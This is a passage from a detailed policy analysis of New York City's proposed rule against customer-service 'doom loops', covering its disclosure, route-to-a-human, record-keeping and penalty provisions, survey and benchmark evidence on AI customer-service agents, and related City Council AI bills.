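The notice that the customer is not dealing with a human has to come at the start of the exchange, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie. A sentence in the website's terms of service would not be enough, nor would a chatbot notice that appears only when the customer asks.

The notice adds little to an old phone menu, since few callers mistake "press 2 for billing" for a conversation. It matters more for newer voice systems, which can have a natural voice and a first name. A customer who thinks "Anna" is an employee may spend ten minutes explaining a problem the software can't fix, or trust a promise that no employee has approved. The notice gives that customer a reason to look sooner for a way to reach an employee.

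The notice also costs a business little, because it can add a line to a chat window or record a new greeting in an afternoon. But the notice doesn't improve the help customers get. The former gym member could learn in the first message that the gym uses a chatbot and still get the article on how to read a bill.

### The ban on doom loops

The central provision, as Brinsa describes it, would prohibit a business from promising customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their problem or giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong information.

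Under this wording, a single bad answer probably wouldn't break the rule. A chatbot might misunderstand a question and answer correctly after a second message, as most human agents do several times a day. The word "unreasonably" gives businesses more leeway. A phone menu may have a good reason to ask for an account number again if the caller left out a digit, but there is no such reason for the gym's chatbot to send the same article in reply to two different descriptions of the same charge.

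The provision might not cover a case like Air Canada's, in which a chatbot gave Jake Moffatt one clear, false answer about bereavement fares and no loop followed. A New Yorker in the same position might do better to rely on the existing ban on deceptive statements, which doesn't require repetition. But if the chatbot had given the same false answer to 500 customers, DCWP could argue that the airline had repeatedly given wrong information, even though each customer heard it only once.

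The ban also applies only when a business promises customer service. A "Help" button or a support number on a receipt would presumably count as such a promise. As Brinsa describes the provision, it might not cover a business that openly sells everything as final and offers no support. Few large companies could do this without losing customers, so the gap is probably small.

Sundaram reports a more general duty to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". This could cover a system that is very slow, even if it never returns customers to where they started, such as a phone line that plays 15 minutes of advertisements before it reads out an account balance.

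### Why the city calls this deceptive and unconscionable

A doom loop would count as both a deceptive and an unconscionable trade practice. It would be deceptive, usually because the business promises help that it doesn't provide.

The unconscionability argument starts from the price. Someone who buys a broken blender and can't get a refund has paid for something unusable. Brinsa reports that the draft treats this as a gross disparity between what the customer paid and received. The financial harms that the city lists in support of the rule fit this argument well. They include unresolved billing errors, unauthorized charges, refunds that people can't obtain and accounts they can't get into. The city would have had a harder time tying the rule to a law about price and value if it had relied mainly on how annoying chatbots are.

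The law's other test of unconscionability, whether a business unfairly takes advantage of a customer's lack of knowledge or ability, could also apply. A company knows which words will make its phone system transfer a call, but its customers have to guess. Those who are less comfortable with technology or speak limited English will usually take longer to guess right.

A company challenging the rule might point out that the Consumer Protection Law covers practices "in the sale, lease, rental, or loan" of goods and services, or in offering them, while most customer service happens after the sale. The city could reply that support is part of what the customer bought, because businesses use it as a selling point. That argument is stronger for a gym membership, which the customer pays for every month, than for a toaster bought two years ago.

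The city has already relied on similar reasoning for subscriptions. DCWP's notice proposing the click-to-cancel rule said the agency wanted to protect consumers from "deceptive and unconscionable trade practices relating to subscription offers". Cancellation also happens after the customer signs up. If a court upheld that rule against a challenge, DCWP would have a useful precedent for defending this one, while a defeat would suggest that this rule could also be struck down.

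### How a customer would reach a person

The draft relies on the rebuttable presumption against businesses that offer no way to reach a person, rather than flatly ordering them to put customers through to an employee.

With the presumption, DCWP would only have to show that a business uses an automated system with no route to a person, which an investigator could check with a phone call. The business would then have to produce evidence that it was treating customers properly anyway. Without the presumption, DCWP would have to collect transcripts or recordings and show that the answers were bad often enough to be unreasonable.

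A business that offered a route to a person would avoid the presumption, but DCWP could still try to prove a doom loop. For example, a business might let callers press 0 to reach a person but mention this only at the end of a six-minute recording. The option wouldn't help callers who hung up before then.

According to Brinsa, a customer must be able to ask for an employee in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". That step puts the customer in line, and the business has to give an estimated wait. Even a long estimate is useful, because a customer who hears "35 minutes" can decide whether to stay. A business that regularly told people five minutes and kept them waiting for 40 would be giving misleading information, which the Consumer Protection Law already forbids.

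The seven alternatives that Brinsa lists, for times when no employee is available or the line is unreasonably long, differ a lot in how much they would help the former gym member, who is trying to dispute the $60 charge at nine in the evening:

| What the business could offer | What the former gym member could do with it |
|---|---|
| The hours when employees are available | Try again the next day |
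| A phone number | Call it, though nobody may answer at that hour |
| A live chat | Settle the dispute that evening, if someone is on duty |
| A contact form | Describe the charge and wait for a reply |
| A number for text messages | Send the details and keep the phone free |
| An email address | Attach proof of the cancellation and keep a copy |
| A way to leave a message and request a callback | Leave the details and find out when to expect an answer |

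The business chooses which of these to offer. Announcing its opening hours is likely to cost the least, since the gym wouldn't have to answer any extra messages, but it is the least useful option for someone who works during those hours. Only the callback option in Brinsa's list has a deadline for the answer. A contact form with no deadline may be little better than the chatbot if nobody reads the messages.

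The phone number is an odd alternative for a customer who has already gone back and forth between a chatbot and a phone menu. In the gym example, the chatbot suggested only the number that the customer had already called. The rule would still help, because the phone menu is also an automated system and would need its own route to a person. During opening hours, pressing 0 there would put the customer in line. Late in the evening, though, the phone line could offer its own alternative, so the customer might go from the chatbot to the phone and end up with a contact form.

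Because of these conditions, the rule is weaker than the press summaries suggest. In Brinsa's account, the rule sets no fixed time limit, so the quick connection Gold describes isn't guaranteed. Davy's summary is more accurate, saying businesses would have to offer "a simple way to reach a human representative", but it leaves out the alternatives and the chance to rebut the presumption.

The draft may, however, be stricter than Gold's summary in one respect. Gold describes a right that begins when a chatbot can't meet the customer's request, but Brinsa doesn't mention any need for the chatbot to fail first. If the draft has no such condition, customers could press 0 immediately, even if the machine could have solved their problem. Forrester's worry about longer lines would then apply to the rule, though callbacks would ease it.

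Reaching a person also helps only if that person can fix the problem. Brinsa gives the example of a representative who records a complaint but can't reverse the charge and doesn't know anyone who can. The gym could have this problem if its evening front-desk employee can let members in but has no access to billing.

### Yearly records

Businesses would also have to compile figures on their automated systems at least once a year. According to Brinsa, these include the number of conversations the system resolved without a transfer to a human and the number involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Repeat use is a rough sign that the first attempt didn't work.

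Under the 72-hour count, someone who used a chatbot at noon on Monday and came back at 11 a.m. on Thursday would count as a repeat user, because only 71 hours had passed. Someone who came back on Friday wouldn't. The business has to recognize that both visits came from the same customer, which is easy when people log in but harder when they call from a different phone or switch from the phone to the website. If the gym's phone company and its chatbot supplier keep separate logs, the former gym member could appear as a first-time user in both.

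Counting "resolved" conversations takes more judgment. A business could ask customers whether it had solved their problem, but many won't answer. It could check whether the customer got the refund or new password, which is more reliable but takes more work. Or it could assume that everyone who closed the chat was satisfied, which is easiest but would count the former gym member's abandoned complaint as resolved.

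The draft would also require logs of individual interactions. These would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who entered a queue or received an alternative, as Brinsa explains in a summary of the essay. They wouldn't show whether an employee then corrected the charge or returned the promised call. For example, DCWP could learn from a gym's logs that 300 people had asked for callbacks, but not how many got one.

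The figures could still be useful in an investigation. WilmerHale says a new Research and Analytics Division has made DCWP better able to pursue complex cases based on data. A high share of repeat users could help the agency decide which companies to investigate, and a company with a low share could cite it in its defense.

### "The software did it" would be no defense

One clause in the draft applies beyond customer service. Brinsa reports that, under this clause, having used or relied on a technology would be no defense to a violation of any law or rule that DCWP enforces. He considers the clause more important than the fines.

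DCWP enforces protections for workers as well as consumers, so the clause could matter to people who never contact customer service. Newsroom America reports that in January 2027 the agency will begin enforcing a ban on delivery apps "deactivating" workers, or cutting off their access to work, without just cause or a genuine economic reason. If an app's fraud-detection software wrongly flagged a courier's broken GPS as cheating and deactivated the account, the company couldn't avoid responsibility under the clause by blaming the software. It could still argue that it had just cause and use the software's data as evidence.

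The City Council has passed a ban on personalized pricing, according to WilmerHale. A store that broke the ban also couldn't defend itself by saying that an algorithm had set the price.

In September, DCWP and two other city agencies warned in a joint policy statement that a company stays responsible when its chatbot misleads people. Brinsa points out that the proposal would turn that warning into a rule.

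It is hard to judge how much this clause would change in court. The Canadian tribunal needed no special rule to reject Air Canada's attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot, and an American judge might well do the same. The clause could matter more if a company admitted responsibility for its chatbot but argued that it had bought a respected product, tested it carefully and couldn't have foreseen a strange answer. If "relied on a technology" covers that argument too, companies would bear the risk of unpredictable errors even when they had been careful. They would have a stronger reason to limit what their chatbots can promise, or to demand that suppliers cover the cost of mistakes.

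### Fines and refunds

Brinsa writes that a business that broke the rule would have to pay fines as well as restitution to the customers it harmed. Sundaram gives the fines as $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second, and $3,500 for each later one. The fine for a first violation of the click-to-cancel rule is also $525.

Ten violations would cost $29,575 if DCWP counted each one separately. The first two would add up to $1,575, and the other eight would cost $3,500 each. But Sundaram doesn't report what counts as one violation, and this matters more than the amounts themselves. Suppose the gym's phone line has no route to a person for 30 days, and 200 customers each call it twice during that time. The fines could come to any of these totals:

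| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty phone line as a whole | 1 | $525 |
| Each day | 30 | $99,575 |
| Each customer | 200 | $694,575 |
| Each call | 400 | $1,394,575 |

The lowest total would matter little to a large company. At the CFPB's old and uncertain figure of $0.70 saved per chatbot conversation, a company would make back a $525 fine after 750 conversations. The highest total could put a small gym out of business over a badly configured phone line. DCWP would probably settle many cases for an amount in between, but a business can't plan for that without knowing how the agency counts violations.

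Restitution grows with the harm, so it is a better deterrent when a company has kept a lot of money. A gym that wrongly kept $60 from each of 200 people would owe them $12,000, regardless of how DCWP counted the violations. Restitution does less for people who lost only time. The New Yorker who spent four minutes shouting at the pharmacy's phone system had no charge to get back, so the fine would have to be the main deterrent in a case like that.

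A case may lead to more than fines and refunds. WilmerHale says that DCWP has been willing to seek detailed orders about how a company must operate, and to pursue individuals as well as companies. For a large business, redesigning its phone system under such an order could easily cost more than a few $3,500 fines.

### Three examples

Suppose a furniture store's chatbot opens with a notice that it is automated. Customers who type "agent" join a line with an estimated wait of 40 minutes, or they can choose a callback by noon the next day. The store seems to comply with the proposed rule, because the line is enough if 40 minutes is reasonable, and the callback is a permitted alternative if the wait is unreasonably long.

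The answer could change if the store closed the line and offered only the callback. With employees on duty, it could do this only if the line was unreasonably long, so the store would have to argue that its own service was too slow. This gives stores an incentive to hire too few people, because they could then offer the cheaper option more often. DCWP might accept callback-only service during a holiday rush but would have good reason to object if it happened every day. If the store never made the promised calls, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive, though it would probably need customer complaints to find out.

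A photo storage app charges $3 a month. Its chatbot can reset passwords and explain the prices, but it can't help a customer whose account the app has locked by mistake. The app lists no phone number, email address or contact form, so the customer has no way to reach a person.

The presumption is meant for this situation. DCWP wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot's answers were bad, and the company would have to defend having no route to a person. It might show that the chatbot solves 9,900 of the 10,000 problems it gets each month, but the other 100 customers would still have no way to reach a person, and some of them are paying for photos they can't open. The company's defense would be weaker still if its own records showed that many of the 9,900 came back within 72 hours.

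The company could add an email address, but that alone might not be enough. Brinsa describes the alternatives as options for when no employee is available or the line is too long, and this app has no line. If two people run the whole company and answer every email within a day, their customers can reach a person who can unlock the account, so it would be strange to punish the company for not having a call center. DCWP could specify in the final text when email alone is acceptable.

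The rule would apply even to a phone menu with no AI, such as one that an appliance repair shop installed in 1998, because recordings do all of the communicating until someone picks up. Callers press 1 for opening hours, 2 for billing or 0 for the front desk. The shop already has the single step that Brinsa describes, and after closing time a recording of its opening hours would count as one of the alternatives. It would need a new greeting that says the line is automated, and a way to estimate the wait when the front desk is busy.

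Keeping the records could be the expensive part. A phone system from 1998 may not record who called, so the shop couldn't count how many people called again within 72 hours. Unless the final rule exempts small businesses from record-keeping, the shop might have to replace a menu that serves its callers well, while a company with a much worse chatbot could get the same figures from its existing logs.

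## The evidence that automated service fails customers

The case for guaranteeing customers a way to reach a person depends on how often automated systems leave them stuck and whether a person would then solve the problem. To support the proposal, DCWP cited research by an advocacy group and a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. The survey offers limited evidence of how often customers get stuck, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better. AI systems have also improved a lot since 2023, so the survey may be a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026.

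### Research from a group that supports the rule

According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), DCWP cited recent research by the group and the Center for Law and the Economy at Columbia Law School. This research has received less attention than the Gartner survey. Sundaram doesn't mention it, and the figures Brinsa takes from the draft are Gartner's.

Protect Borrowers, formerly the Student Borrower Protection Center, is not a neutral source. Its lawyers and advocates investigate financial abuses and sue lenders, according to its *About Us* page. It was already campaigning against doom loops in March, when it wrote to the CFPB urging action on complaints about AI customer service for Bilt's new credit cards. In that letter, described in its *Bilt's Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026), the group asked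 for closer supervision and, where appropriate, public enforcement. Its legal director also praised Mamdani and Levine in City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps*, which announced DCWP's earlier proposals on subscriptions and junk fees.

This is a good reason to look at how the researchers chose their cases, but it doesn't make the research wrong. Advocacy groups hear from customers who gave up, whom a company's own figures can easily miss. A collection of borrowers' complaints, like those in the CFPB's 2023 report, doesn't show how often automated service goes wrong. Researchers could estimate how common the problem is among 50 companies by calling each one about the same billing error and counting how many offered a way to reach a person. Even then, lenders might differ from gyms and shops, because a borrower often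 can't switch to another company.

### Gartner's figure for billing disputes

The draft also cites a Gartner survey, as Brinsa reports in Chatbots Behaving Badly. Gartner (2023), which sells advice to customer service managers, surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023. Among those who had used a chatbot, 58% of customers making a return or cancellation got their issue resolved, compared with only 17% of those with a billing dispute.

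Gartner's headline credits the chatbots with resolving these cases, which overstates what they did. The figures cover anyone who used a chatbot "at some stage", so some may have gone on to call an employee who fixed the problem. The chatbots alone may have resolved fewer than 17% of the disputes. But some of the other 83% may also have reached an employee and still not gotten their money back, so being able to press 0 wouldn't have helped them.

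The sample may also be very small. Only 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their most recent customer service interaction, which would be about 40 of the 497. Gartner doesn't say how many people are behind each resolution rate. If it calculated the rates from those 40 people, with their problems split into several types, one success in six billing disputes would produce the 17%.

Billing disputes are also harder than returns, whoever handles them. Stores have a set process for returns, but a customer disputing a charge is telling the company that it made a mistake, and the company may disagree. To blame the chatbot, you'd need to know how often customers win the same disputes when they go straight to an employee. The chatbots would look about as good as employees if that rate were 20%, and much worse if it were 80%.

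The survey began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so most of the chatbots in it were probably scripted. Those plausibly did badly with billing disputes, since they could rarely do more than repeat a policy. But DCWP can't infer from the survey how often a chatbot that can issue refunds would fail today.

The survey also found that customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, despite the large difference in results. They apparently couldn't tell in advance which problems a chatbot could handle, and customers often learn that they picked the wrong channel only after trying it. This finding may be more useful to the city than the survey's better-known ones, because it supports giving customers a way out in the middle of a conversation.

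### Newer surveys of customers

A 2024 Gartner survey, reported in BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*, found that customers fully resolved 14% of their issues through self-service. This figure isn't an update of the earlier 17%, because self-service includes help pages as well as chatbots. A customer who reads a help page and then calls about the rest of the problem may still be happy with the service.

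Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, about seven times as many as in 2023. Its three releases on the results do not break down resolution rates by type of problem. In September, Gartner (2026) reported that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a company's chatbot in their latest service interaction, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. In July, Gartner (2026) reported that the share using company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022.

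Seven percent could still be a lot of chatbot conversations, though businesses could cite the figure as a sign that the city is regulating a minor problem. If eight million New Yorkers each contacted customer service five times a year, 7% would be 2.8 million conversations. The figure also excludes phone menus, which the proposed rule covers.

Customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as a company's own chatbot. An outside tool could help the former gym member write a better complaint, but the customer would still have to deal with the gym to get the $60 back.

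In August, Gartner (2026) reported that 87% of customers consider it essential to have the option of a human agent when a company uses generative AI, which is the figure that best supports the city's position. Half also said that service is easier when companies use generative AI, so many people seem to want both the technology and the option of a human. The 87% figure doesn't show how many customers would use that option, or how they would feel about it if it meant a longer wait. The survey also included business customers, whom the city's rule wouldn't protect.

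Still, a visible option to reach a human might make chatbots more popular. When Gartner asked people unwilling to use AI for customer service what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. Some customers who now call an employee immediately might try the chatbot first if they trusted that they could still reach a person, which would offset some of the extra calls that Forrester expects from a one-button rule.

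A chatbot may waste customers' time. Only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so even if a company improves its chatbot, the people it failed before may never try the new version.

### How the containment rate hides failures

A business has better data than any survey because it can look at every conversation. But if it judges its chatbot by the containment rate, the share of automated conversations that end without reaching an employee, it can't tell a customer who got help from one who gave up.

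Suppose a gym chain's chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a month (all numbers here are invented). In 800 of them the customer never reaches an employee, so the containment rate is 80%. The chatbot solves the problem in 500 of those 800, and the customer gives up in the other 300. The chatbot therefore solves only half the problems people bring to it.

The chain can also raise its containment rate by making its service worse. Suppose it removes the "talk to a person" button, and half of the 200 customers who would have reached an employee give up instead:

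| | With the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solved the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Customer reached an employee | 200 | 100 |
| Customer gave up | 300 | 400 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |
| Share solved by the chatbot | 50% | 50% |

The chatbot is no better than before, and 100 more customers have gone without help, but a manager who watches only the containment rate will see an improvement. This can happen even if no one at the chain wants customers to give up.

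The repeat-use figure in DCWP's draft would show some of the harm. If 120 of the 300 customers who gave up came back within 72 hours, the chain would have to count them. The figure would miss the other 180, who might have written off the money, sent a letter or waited until the next weekend to try again.

The count would also include satisfied customers who returned with a new question, so it works better for spotting changes than for measuring failure. If 40% of frustrated customers still returned after the chain removed its button, the count would rise from 120 to 160 while the containment rate also rose. A DCWP investigator who saw both figures would have good reason to ask what had changed.

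It's less clear that companies profit from this. In a separate survey of 1,303 senior leaders across several industries, Gartner found that only 24% of customer service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the poor results more to a mismatch with what customers expect than to the technology, and warns companies against turning chatbots into "containment traps".

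### How capable AI agents have become

A modern customer service chatbot can be an AI agent, a language model that can answer questions and also take actions such as changing a booking. Researchers can test how well an agent does this by inventing a company and having the agent handle its customer service.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind in *τ-bench*. Their company, Sierra, sells AI customer service agents. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent gets a company's policy and tools to look up and change that company's records. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the correct outcome. The agent must also have given the customer any information the task calls for, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains.

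This is a much better measure than containment. The gym's chatbot would pass only if the membership records showed the $60 refund and no unwanted changes, however friendly the conversation was.

In 2024 the strongest agents, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks. By October 2026, when Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, published results for a corrected Japanese version, the best models completed most of them:

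| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 51.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

The telecom tasks involve troubleshooting a mobile phone, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed these tasks, and stronger models have come out since. A company with a good model and the right connections to its own systems could probably automate most work of this kind.

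But a company could also pick a small, cheap model that fails most of its customers. Those customers would see the same sort of chat window and, under the city's rule, the same notice that the service is automated. They would have no easy way to tell whether the agent succeeds in 99% of cases or 34% until they had spent time on it.

Automated agents can also perform worse in languages other than English. On the airline tasks that Yano and colleagues didn't have to repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% in English and 85.4% in Japanese, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 82.9% to 52.8%. Some of the gap may come from the simulated customers, which probably followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese. Still, a company that tests its chatbot only in English could miss how badly it serves New Yorkers who write to it in another language.

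### Mistakes in the tests

Errors in the test caused some of the early failures. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes some in which the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed. GPT-4o may therefore have been better at the job than its score suggested.

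Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in a revised version were still invalid. For example, a customer might have several payment cards but no instructions about which one to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing the card in the answer key.

Yano and colleagues also found a scoring mistake that made weak models look good. When an agent gave an empty reply, the test treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and excluded the conversation from the score if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline conversations with empty replies but still scored 93.3%. When they counted those conversations as failures, its score on the English test fell to 28.7%. A business makes much the same mistake when its figures exclude customers who gave up.

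### Succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) calls it a deliberately strict measure.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For a business, this is roughly the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result, though the 90% matters more to any one customer.

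A chatbot that always solves nine of ten equally common types of problem and never solves the tenth also averages 90%. Its pass^8 is 90% too, because all its failures are on the same type of problem.

Customers of the two chatbots need different remedies. If a chatbot fails at random, a customer can start a new chat and will probably succeed the second time. If it never solves a certain type of problem, rephrasing won't help, and customers with that problem need a person, or at least a different chatbot.

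*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026), a test of agents at an imaginary bank, suggests that they often fail in the second way. Instead of being given a short policy, the agent must search 698 documents for the bank's rules and some of the tools it needs. The 97 tasks include replacing cards and disputing transactions, and each requires 18.6 documents on average. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

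The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of first attempts, and none succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4% of the tasks. An agent with a 25.5% chance on every task would succeed in all four attempts on only about 0.4% of them. So the agents must have handled some tasks fairly reliably and had little chance on many others. A bank could give an agent like this the tasks it reliably completes and send the rest to employees.

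Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents, so they didn't have to search for them, the best agent completed only 39.7% of the tasks. The agents had trouble applying rules that depended on one another and on the customer's account.

These scores come from older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and current models may do much better. But the test is closer than the airline and retail tasks to the disputes that worry the city, because a bank's employees also have to work out which of several overlapping rules applies. An agent that can change a flight may not be able to sort out a contested charge.

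### Simulated customers and real ones

The customer in all of these tests is a language model, which can misunderstand its instructions. When GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 retail conversations in the Japanese test, Yano and colleagues used another model to look for the causes. It attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test itself. By that count, the agent was at fault in about 7% of the 342 conversations.

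Real customers could be harder to help. They may not know their account number, may describe the wrong problem, or may have to return to work after ten minutes. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers in tests like these. A system that scores 90% with simulated customers could therefore score higher or lower with real ones.

A more basic problem with applying the scores to a business is that the test agents have the tools they need, such as permission to change an order, while a gym may give its chatbot none. Keller says in Gartner's July release that many companies' chatbots are still designed mainly to answer questions.

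The tests are good evidence that companies can now automate much more customer service than they could in 2023, but they don't show that companies have done it well.

### How to test the route to a person

Neither the Gartner surveys nor the τ-bench tests compare automated service with human service on the same problems. Employees make mistakes too, and some customers may prefer an imperfect chatbot to half an hour on hold.

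A company could run the comparison by randomly assigning customers to its chatbot or an employee. If customers chose for themselves, those with difficult problems might ask for a person more often, which would make employees look worse than they are.

The results might not clearly favor chatbots or employees. Suppose the chatbot correctly solved 70% of billing disputes in four minutes, while employees solved 85% after an average wait of 20 minutes. A customer disputing a $5 charge might prefer the chatbot, while one disputing $500 might prefer to wait for an employee. The company would also have to follow up with people who gave up, because a satisfaction survey given only at the end of the chat would miss many of the angriest customers.

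The city's rule wouldn't ban chatbots, though, so the more useful comparison is between a chatbot that lets customers reach a person and the same chatbot without that option. A large company could show a "talk to a person" button to half its customers, chosen at random, and check two weeks later how many in each group had their problem solved and how much time it took them. If the button helped many more people get their money back, that would be far better evidence for the rule than the 2023 survey. If it made little difference, the city might do more good by pushing companies to let their chatbots and employees issue refunds.

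## October to December 2026: comments, objections and the path to adoption

By early December 2026, DCWP had announced no changes to the customer service rule, and the comment period was open until December 18. Meanwhile, business groups were objecting to a set of AI bills before the City Council, and some of their arguments also apply to this rule.

### Comments and the November hearing

The pharmacy customer who wanted only a voicemail inbox wrote one of the first comments to get attention. Brinsa recounts in Chatbots Behaving Badly that the customer would rather spend three hours in standstill traffic on the Cross Bronx, in 95-degree heat without air conditioning, than return the pharmacy's call. If there was a problem with the insurance or dosage, the customer could either go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the prescription.

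Under the draft, this customer might not get the inbox, because a pharmacy could choose to announce its opening hours instead of taking messages. DCWP could fix this by requiring at least one option that lets customers leave information. That would cost the pharmacy little, though an employee would have to check the inbox.

One comment can't show how common the problem is. People who comment on city rules also aren't typical customers, since someone who gave up on a chatbot during a lunch break may not have time to write to DCWP either. The city posts comments publicly and advises people to leave out personal details, according to City of New York's *Proposed Rules*. That is sensible, but it may discourage people from describing a disputed debt or a missing prescription in useful detail.

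No account of the November 19 hearing had turned up by early December, so it isn't clear who testified or what they asked for. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has posted comments and transcripts from earlier hearings, and may do the same for this one. People could submit written comments, including replies to the testimony, for another 29 days after the hearing.

### What the rule might do to the savings from automation

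Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, discussed the proposal with the retail publication Chain Store Age in early November. He expects companies to keep automating customer service but to plan their staffing more carefully and save less money, according to Davy.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that he is right. Suppose a retailer pays $6 for each conversation with an employee and $0.50 for each conversation with its chatbot. Without the chatbot, 100 customers cost it $600. If all 100 start with the chatbot and 20 go on to an employee, the total is $170, so the retailer saves $430. If a clearer route to a person raises the number who go on to an employee to 30, the retailer still saves $370.

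In this example the rule would reduce the savings by about a seventh, which isn't enough to make the retailer abandon its chatbot. Some of the lost savings weren't real efficiency, because they came from customers who needed an employee and gave up. The effect would be larger at a company whose chatbot solves few problems, since many more of its customers would ask for a person.

### The City Council's AI bills

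On October 5, two weeks before DCWP proposed the rule, the City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. The city called it the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Levine spoke. The Chief reports that technology companies, worker advocates and former AI researchers also testified, and that two of the researchers warned about the dangers of advanced AI. A lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, testified too. In the title of its account, the group urged the Council to address harms that New Yorkers already face (EPIC, 2026).

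The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, submitted testimony on ten bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, described several of them:

| Bill number | What it involves | The Chamber's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2599 and 2603 | Requirements for chatbots and disclosure | Could cover ordinary customer assistance tools by accident |
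| 2600 and 2605 | Private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers | Opposed, as likely to encourage speculative lawsuits |
| 2601 and 504 | Reports of AI incidents; deceptive deepfakes | Supported the aims but wanted time to verify incidents and narrow rules on deepfakes |
| 2602 | Outside validation before a company may sell or deploy an AI system | Should apply only to clearly defined high-risk uses |

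The Chamber did not discuss DCWP's rule in this testimony. Its worry about covering customer service by accident wouldn't apply to the rule, which is meant to cover customer service. Its opposition to private lawsuits suggests it would dislike the POWER Act, which would let customers sue over violations of the Consumer Protection Law.

Tomkowitz also argued that the city should concentrate on high-risk AI. That standard would probably exclude a gym's phone menu, since a customer is unlikely to lose more than a few hours and a modest sum. But if 100,000 New Yorkers each fail to recover a wrongful $60 charge, they lose $6 million in total, and a rule limited to high-risk AI would not address those losses.

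The Chamber's concern about conflicting local rules is harder to dismiss. A company that serves customers nationwide could face slightly different requirements in New York City and elsewhere. Levine hopes other places will copy the city. "We want this idea to spread," he told reporters, according to Sundaram. That would help companies if other governments adopted similar wording, but make the problem worse if each wrote its own version.

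The software industry group SIIA led a coalition letter on the same Council hearing. CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing* dates the letter October 5, so it can't have been a response to DCWP's draft either, but it shows that technology trade groups were already working together on the city's AI legislation.

Council member Frank Morano was also promoting a chatbot privacy bill that month. It would let people see their own chat logs and require companies to get adults' consent before using their conversations to train AI, according to Talkers' *NYC Councilman Morano Pushing Chatbot Privacy Bill* (2026). Chatbot providers would also have to tell users they are dealing with AI. If both measures passed, a store's chatbot might have to meet two disclosure requirements, though one well-written notice could probably satisfy both.

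### Are the rule's terms too vague?

Some of the draft's most important terms are open to argument, including "reasonable," "unreasonably long" and "substantially all." A store manager can't tell from the word "unreasonably" whether a 15-minute queue is long enough for the store to offer callbacks. Tomkowitz made a similar objection to some of the Council's bills, arguing that businesses can't estimate their costs or duties when standards are undefined.

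Replacing these words with numbers would make the rule clearer but could make it worse. If DCWP set a ten-minute limit on waiting, a large company could keep everyone waiting for nine minutes and still comply, while a shop with two employees might break the rule every time both were busy.

"Substantially all" would be just as hard to turn into a number. Suppose a chatbot sends nine 50-word messages and an employee sends one five-word message. The chatbot has sent 90% of the messages but about 99% of the words. A company just above the city's threshold would have an incentive to choose a measure that put it below.

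DCWP could keep the general standard and add a safe harbor, meaning a specific practice that always counts as compliance. For example, the final rule could treat any wait under five minutes as reasonable and let DCWP judge longer waits by their circumstances. Businesses that wanted certainty could keep their waits under five minutes. DCWP could also publish examples showing, for instance, whether an employee who clicks "send" on replies from a language model does enough of the communicating to comply.

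When Colorado was writing rules on automated decisions and chatbots, the Chamber asked for another kind of protection, a "notice-and-cure" system that gives a business a chance to fix a violation before it faces a penalty (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Under a similar system in New York, DCWP could warn the gym that its phone line gives callers no way to reach a person and fine it only if it did nothing within 30 days.

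The grace period would be fair to a gym that made an honest mistake. But a company could leave customers stuck until it received a warning, then fix the problem and pay nothing. DCWP could limit that risk by offering the grace period only for a first violation and still requiring refunds for customers who had already lost money.

### The cost for small businesses

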